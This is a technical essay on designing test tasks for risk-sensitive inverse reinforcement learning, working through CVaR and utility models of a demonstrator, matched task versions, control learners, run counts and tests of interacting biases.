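Unknown odds need a separate task because people treat them differently from known odds. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix. People offered $10 for drawing a red ball prefer the first urn, and they still prefer it when the prize is for black instead. No single belief about the second urn explains both choices.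 A task with hidden odds would therefore mix this aversion to ambiguity with aversion to risk.

Deriving the behavior requires a model of the demonstrator. A common one is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes. With α = 1 it is the ordinary average. With α = ⅔, the worst outcomes of the gamble are the losing half and a further sixth in which the demonstrator wins, so the gamble is worth (⅙ × 8)/⅔ = 2. For any α above ½, its value is

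$$R\left(1 - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\right)$$

The calculation shows a flaw in the task. A learner that correctly assumes α = ⅔ values the gamble at R/4, so it can infer from the demonstrator's choice only that R is at most 12. It can't determine whether the prize is better than 7 points, so it could fail despite its correct assumption. A second demonstration fixes this. Offered 1.9 points for sure, the demonstrator gambles, so R/4 is at least 1.9 and R is at least 7.6. The correct learner now takes the prize, while the average-maximizing learner puts R between 3.8 and 6 and still takes the 7.

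The test also needs a second choice, between the prize and 13 points for sure. Otherwise an agent that always took the prize would pass.

### Two matched versions

The first matched version removes chance from the demonstrations. The demonstrator prefers the prize to 7.6 points, and 12 points to the prize. These amounts are four times those in the gambles, so the correct learner again puts R between 7.6 and 12. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that an agent's attitude to risk does not affect its optimal behavior when transitions are deterministic. A learner with the wrong assumption about risk should therefore pass this version.

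But removing chance also hides other flaws, such as the one RiskyPath detects in the trajectory version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. A second matched version keeps the gamble and makes the demonstrator risk-neutral, so it gambles rather than take 3.8 points but takes 6 points rather than gamble. The table gives the range each learner would infer for a prize worth 8 points.

| Demonstrations | Learner that assumes averages | Trajectory model | Learner with the correct α |
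|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, risk-averse demonstrator | 3.8–6 | 2.5–3.7 | 7.6–12 |
| Gambles, risk-neutral demonstrator | 7.6–12 | 4.5–6.7 | 7.6–12 |
| No chance | 7.6–12 | 7.6–12 | 7.6–12 |

The trajectory model gives the gamble a weight of ½e^R + ½ and a sure 3 points a weight of e³, so it overvalues gambles and needs a lower R to explain why anyone would refuse one. The middle row shows that the model fails even when the demonstrator isn't risk-averse. Without that row, an experimenter would blame the failure on risk aversion.

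### Learners with a known answer

The learners in the second and fourth columns can be the same program with α set to 1 or to the demonstrator's value. If the learner with α = 1 passes the risk-averse version, the task doesn't detect the defect. If the learner with the demonstrator's α fails, something else is wrong with the task or the program.

Osband and colleagues had natural controls of this kind in bsuite. Their memory experiment included two agents whose networks have no memory between steps, and neither learned anything once the task required remembering across steps. Their exploration experiment, Deep Sea, is an N-by-N grid in which the agent earns the main reward only by moving right on every step. Random behavior succeeds with probability 1/2^N. Of three agents tested, only the one designed for exploration did well.

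### Passing RiskyPath and failing here

The causal version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning passes RiskyPath because it averages over what might happen next, as the demonstrator in that task does. The same averaging makes it fail here. In its model, the probability of taking the sure 3 points is 1/(1 + e^(R/2 − 3)), and the probability of choosing the gamble over 1.9 points is 1/(1 + e^(1.9 − R/2)). Their product is greatest when R/2 is halfway between 1.9 and 3, so the method estimates the prize, R, at 4.9 points. An agent that follows the same choice model then takes 7 points over the prize 89% of the time.

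When the demonstrations involve no chance, the same learner estimates 9.8 and takes the prize 94% of the time, so its procedure for fitting rewards works and only its assumption about the demonstrator is wrong. But the experimenter has to fix the rewards for points at their true values, because a learner that estimated a separate reward for every outcome would have no demonstration that compares the prize with 7 points.

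### Where the score should change

The natural setting to vary is the demonstrator's α. Suppose the demonstrator faces enough different offers to reveal the amount at which it stops gambling. The learner that assumes averages doubles this amount and so estimates

$$\hat R = 16 - \frac{8}{\alpha}$$

Trying for the prize is worth 8 points to a risk-neutral demonstrator (α = 1), 6 at α = 0.8 and 4 at α = ⅔. Its value falls below 7 when α is less than 8/9, so the agent should then switch from the prize to the 7 points. If a learner fails at α = 1, it has a problem other than risk. A learner that fails only at α = 0.6 may be correcting only partly for risk.

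The best policy earns 8 in the first test choice and 13 in the second, and a random one averages 7.5 and 10.5. On a scale where random behavior scores 0 and the best policy scores 1, the learner that assumes averages gets −1 on the first choice and 1 on the second. An agent that always takes the prize gets 1 and −1. Both agents average 0, the same as random behavior, so the experimenter should report the scores for the two choices separately.

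### How many runs are enough

If a program fails in none of DERAIL's 15 runs per task, its true failure rate p could still be fairly high. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which 15 successes in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{15} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

So a perfect record is consistent with a program that fails almost one time in five. Showing that the failure rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. When comparing two versions of a task, if the matched version has no failures in 15 runs, the main version needs at least five in 15 for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test).

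Training from more starting points only shows how much the result depends on chance during training. To test whether the result also holds for other prizes and odds, the program should draw these at random for each run. Bean and colleagues give exams that forbid calculators as an example of what can go wrong when test items aren't random. These exams use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a language model's score on them doesn't predict how it handles larger numbers. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed included any randomly chosen test items.

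### Learners that infer the attitude to risk

In practice, the learner doesn't know α, so the choices have more than one explanation, as with impatient demonstrators. A prize of 4 with a risk-neutral demonstrator fits the gambles as well as a prize of 8 with α = ⅔. Gambles for known stakes can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the demonstrator gambles for 8 points when the alternative is 1.9 and refuses when it is 2.1, and makes the same choices when the stake is the prize. From the first pair of choices, the learner can infer that the demonstrator values an even chance of winning at 24% to 26% of the stake. The second pair then puts R between 7.2 and 8.8, so the learner knows to choose the prize over 7 points.

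Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning is designed to make such inferences. Majumdar and colleagues model the demonstrator as considering a set of possible probabilities and judging each action by the worst of them. A demonstrator with α = ⅔ acts as if the chance of winning the gamble might be as low as ¼. The algorithm starts with every possible set of odds and uses each demonstration to rule some out. If the demonstrator's costs are also unknown, it infers products of cost weights and probabilities, and can separate the two only approximately.

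Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extended this to longer plans and tested it on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person had to follow a car as closely as possible without hitting it, while that car randomly kept going, sped up, braked or changed lanes every 1.5 seconds. The researchers fitted two models to one minute of driving, one that accounted for risk and one that didn't, and used them to predict another minute. Modeling risk reduced the error in predicted distance by 22% for the most cautious driver and by 2.6% for a driver who seemed risk-neutral.

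The improvement appears where the theory predicts, but better predictions do not show that the inferred costs are right, because nobody knows a driver's true costs. The participants also didn't know the odds. The cautious driver acted as if the car ahead would brake 50% to 85% of the time, when the true figure was 30%. This could reflect risk aversion, ambiguity aversion or a mistaken belief about the odds. A task with a simulated demonstrator and stated odds can distinguish these explanations.

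Lazzati and Metelli use a different model, in which the demonstrator maximizes the average of a utility function U of the total return. If U is the square root, the gamble for 8 is again worth 2 points, because ½√8 = √2. The two models predict different choices if the demonstrator already has 100 points. The square-root demonstrator then gambles instead of taking the 3, since ½√108 + ½√100 is about 10.20 and √103 is about 10.15. CVaR rises by exactly 100 for both options, so a CVaR demonstrator still takes the 3. When Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members how they would act in a small decision problem, 10 gave answers that depended on how much they had already won. This favors the utility model, though an experimenter could easily include both kinds of demonstrator. A third kind could come from *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which uses a model based on prospect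 theory, where people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

Their results also limit what any learner can do. Even if the learner knows the reward, demonstrations in one environment generally fit several utility functions, which can predict different behavior elsewhere. They prove that behavior across all possible environments identifies the utility function, but that is far more data than anyone could collect. They leave the harder problem of learning the reward and the utility function together for later work.

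A recent method shows why the task should include both a refused gamble and an accepted one. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) compares whole distributions of returns and penalizes a reward function wherever the learner's distribution lies above the demonstrator's. If the learner gambles while the demonstrator takes 3 points, the learner's return is higher in the half of cases where the gamble wins, so the penalty is ½(R − 3). Ignoring the method's prior over rewards, this pushes the estimated prize toward 3, even lower than comparing averages would.

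The method also trains a cautious policy, which would refuse the gamble and avoid the penalty. But it fixes the degree of caution in advance, with α = 0.05 in most experiments. At that level the gamble is worth nothing, so the policy would take 1.9 points where the demonstrator gambled. Observing only that the policy refused the gamble would not reveal this difference from the demonstrator.

### A prediction for a driving simulator

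The last step is to use the small task to predict what will happen in a larger one. The driving game is a good choice if a program replaces the human driver, so that the true costs and α are known. A cautious driver leaves a large gap because the car ahead might brake. A learner that assumes the driver minimizes average cost may conclude that the driver dislikes being close. The prediction is that if the car ahead then keeps a constant speed, the driver will close the gap but the learner's policy will not. The extra gap should grow as α falls and disappear at α = 1. If a learner with the correct α leaves just as large a gap, the prediction is wrong.

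The human data make this plausible but not certain. For one driver in Singh and colleagues' study, ignoring risk raised the inferred weight on being too close from 0.07 to 0.19 and lowered the weight on falling behind from 0.64 to 0.23, as the prediction implies. For the most cautious driver, it halved the weight on being too close. An experimenter who had seen only the first driver could easily have described the effect as general. This is a good reason to write down the prediction before the run, along with the smallest extra gap that would count as support.

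### Environments with one adjustable property

Building matched versions by hand is slow. In Synthetic Monitoring Environments, Pleiss and colleagues generate them automatically. States and actions are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The program first creates a random neural network to serve as the best policy, then rewards the agent for matching it. If e is the average difference between the agent's action and the best one, the reward for a step is

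$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - 4e\bigr)$$

An experimenter can separately change the number of inputs, the number of actions, the delay before rewards arrive, the smallest match that earns a reward, the complexity of the best policy, and how badly an agent can do before the episode ends. When Pleiss and colleagues varied these, PPO handled delayed rewards best, while another algorithm, SAC, handled large numbers of inputs and actions best.

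Knowing the best policy gives an exact upper limit for the score, but the lower limit needs correcting. Pleiss and colleagues state that an agent that always chooses 0.5 would earn a return of 0. Its average error e is 0.25, where the reward reaches zero, but the reward stays at zero for larger errors and is positive for smaller ones. If the best actions are evenly spread, as the design intends, this agent earns 25% of the maximum with one action and about 12% with the default four, which a negative control would have revealed.

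One of their experiments comes close to reward learning. They mixed the best policy's actions with those of a second random network and trained behavioral cloning on the result. With a simple best policy and no mixing, the clone's actions matched the best ones almost perfectly (0.998, where always choosing 0.5 scores 0.75). With the most complex policy, again with no mixing, the match fell to 0.80. Because only the policy's complexity changed, the drop showed that complexity alone could make cloning fail when given 50,000 recorded steps.

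Adapting these environments to reward learning would take at least four changes:

- *Rewards that depend on consequences.* An agent that copies the best action at each step gets full reward, so imitation is all the task requires. The reward should depend on the states the agent reaches, which means computing the best policy by planning.
- *Chance.* Adding random shifts to the deterministic transitions would keep the states evenly spread, but it would not be enough to test attitudes to risk. Matching the best action would still earn full reward every time, without risk.
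- *No leaks.* When rewards are delayed, the agent's input includes the reward it has built up so far, and episodes can end early after a poor action. The experimenter would have to remove both.
- *Settings for the human data.* The experimenter should be able to vary the number of demonstrations or comparisons, the teacher's error rate, and a systematic bias such as α.

The first change removes the design's main convenience, because finding the best policy now takes computation. Planning can still find it exactly in a world with a few hundred states.

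### Checking what a set of tasks measures

A designer with several tasks can check whether each one measures the failure it is labeled with by testing each failure in several formats, an approach that Desai and colleagues adapted for benchmarks. For example, testing risk aversion, termination bias and distractors in a grid, on a simulated robot and in text would give nine tests, or 36 pairs. Nine of those pairs test the same failure in different formats, and another nine test different failures in the same format. The experimenter ranks a set of learners on each test and correlates the rankings. The labels are credible if the rankings correlate strongly between tests of the same failure in different formats, and more strongly than between tests that share only a format.

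Desai and colleagues also compared individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted one statistical model that gives every language model a single ability and another that gives it two, one per benchmark. If two abilities predict held-out answers no better than one, the benchmarks may measure the same thing. The same comparison would work with passes and failures in individual training runs.

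The small number of learners is a serious limit. Desai and colleagues compared 53 language models, whereas DERAIL compared about ten programs. With ten, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from zero. Three versions of GAIL also provide less information than three unrelated algorithms. Desai and colleagues accounted for similarities between related models by resampling whole model families when estimating uncertainty.

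General ability can also make unrelated tests agree. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant ability a standard statistical model extracts from benchmark scores mostly reflects the language model's size. His alternative lets size influence abilities and abilities influence scores, and it allows for measurement error. It predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws.

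In small reward learning tasks, skill at policy search probably confounds correlations between scores, as size does elsewhere. With matched versions of a task, a simple correction is to correlate the drop in each learner's score when the cause is present, rather than its raw score. A learner that searches badly scores low on both versions, so taking the difference removes much of the effect of poor search. The difference is noisier than a raw score because it contains the errors of both scores.

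### Testing failures in pairs

A task that isolates one problem makes a failure easy to explain, but real data usually contain several problems at once, and these can cancel or reinforce each other. In NoisyObs, noise seems to have offset weak exploration. In language models, correcting one bias can shift another.

To see how this happens, suppose the gamble's prize is again worth 8. Some demonstrators are risk-averse, with a square-root utility, and some wrongly believe that the chance of winning is 71% instead of 50%. The learner knows the true odds and sees the largest sure amount that each demonstrator would give up for the gamble.

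| Demonstrator | Gives up at most | Estimate, assuming averages | Estimate, assuming risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, correct odds | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Risk-averse, correct odds | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Risk-neutral, overoptimistic | 5.7 | 11.3 | 22.6 |
| Risk-averse, overoptimistic | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The learner that assumes averages fails when a person has either bias alone but succeeds when they have both. If a developer noticed the failure in the second row and corrected for risk aversion, the learner's estimate in the last row would double to 16. Tests of one bias at a time would support this correction, even though it would make the agent worse for people with both biases.

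The pair test cannot replace the single tests, though. An experimenter who ran only the test in the last row would conclude that the learner handles risk-averse people well, when it is actually benefiting from a second error. The learner would fail once the demonstrators knew the true odds. The single tests are needed to explain the pair test's result, which shows whether it is safe to fix one problem at a time.

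A pair test needs four versions of a task: with neither problem, with each alone, and with both. The interaction is the loss with both problems minus the sum of the separate losses. Estimating it as precisely as a single loss takes twice as many runs per version, because it combines four averages instead of two. The nine DERAIL tasks would give 36 pairs. Testing them all is practical when a run takes minutes, but it is unnecessary. The best pairs to test are problems that affect the same estimate, as risk aversion and wrong odds do here, and problems where the remedy for one changes the data involved in the other, as extra exploration does in comparison learning.
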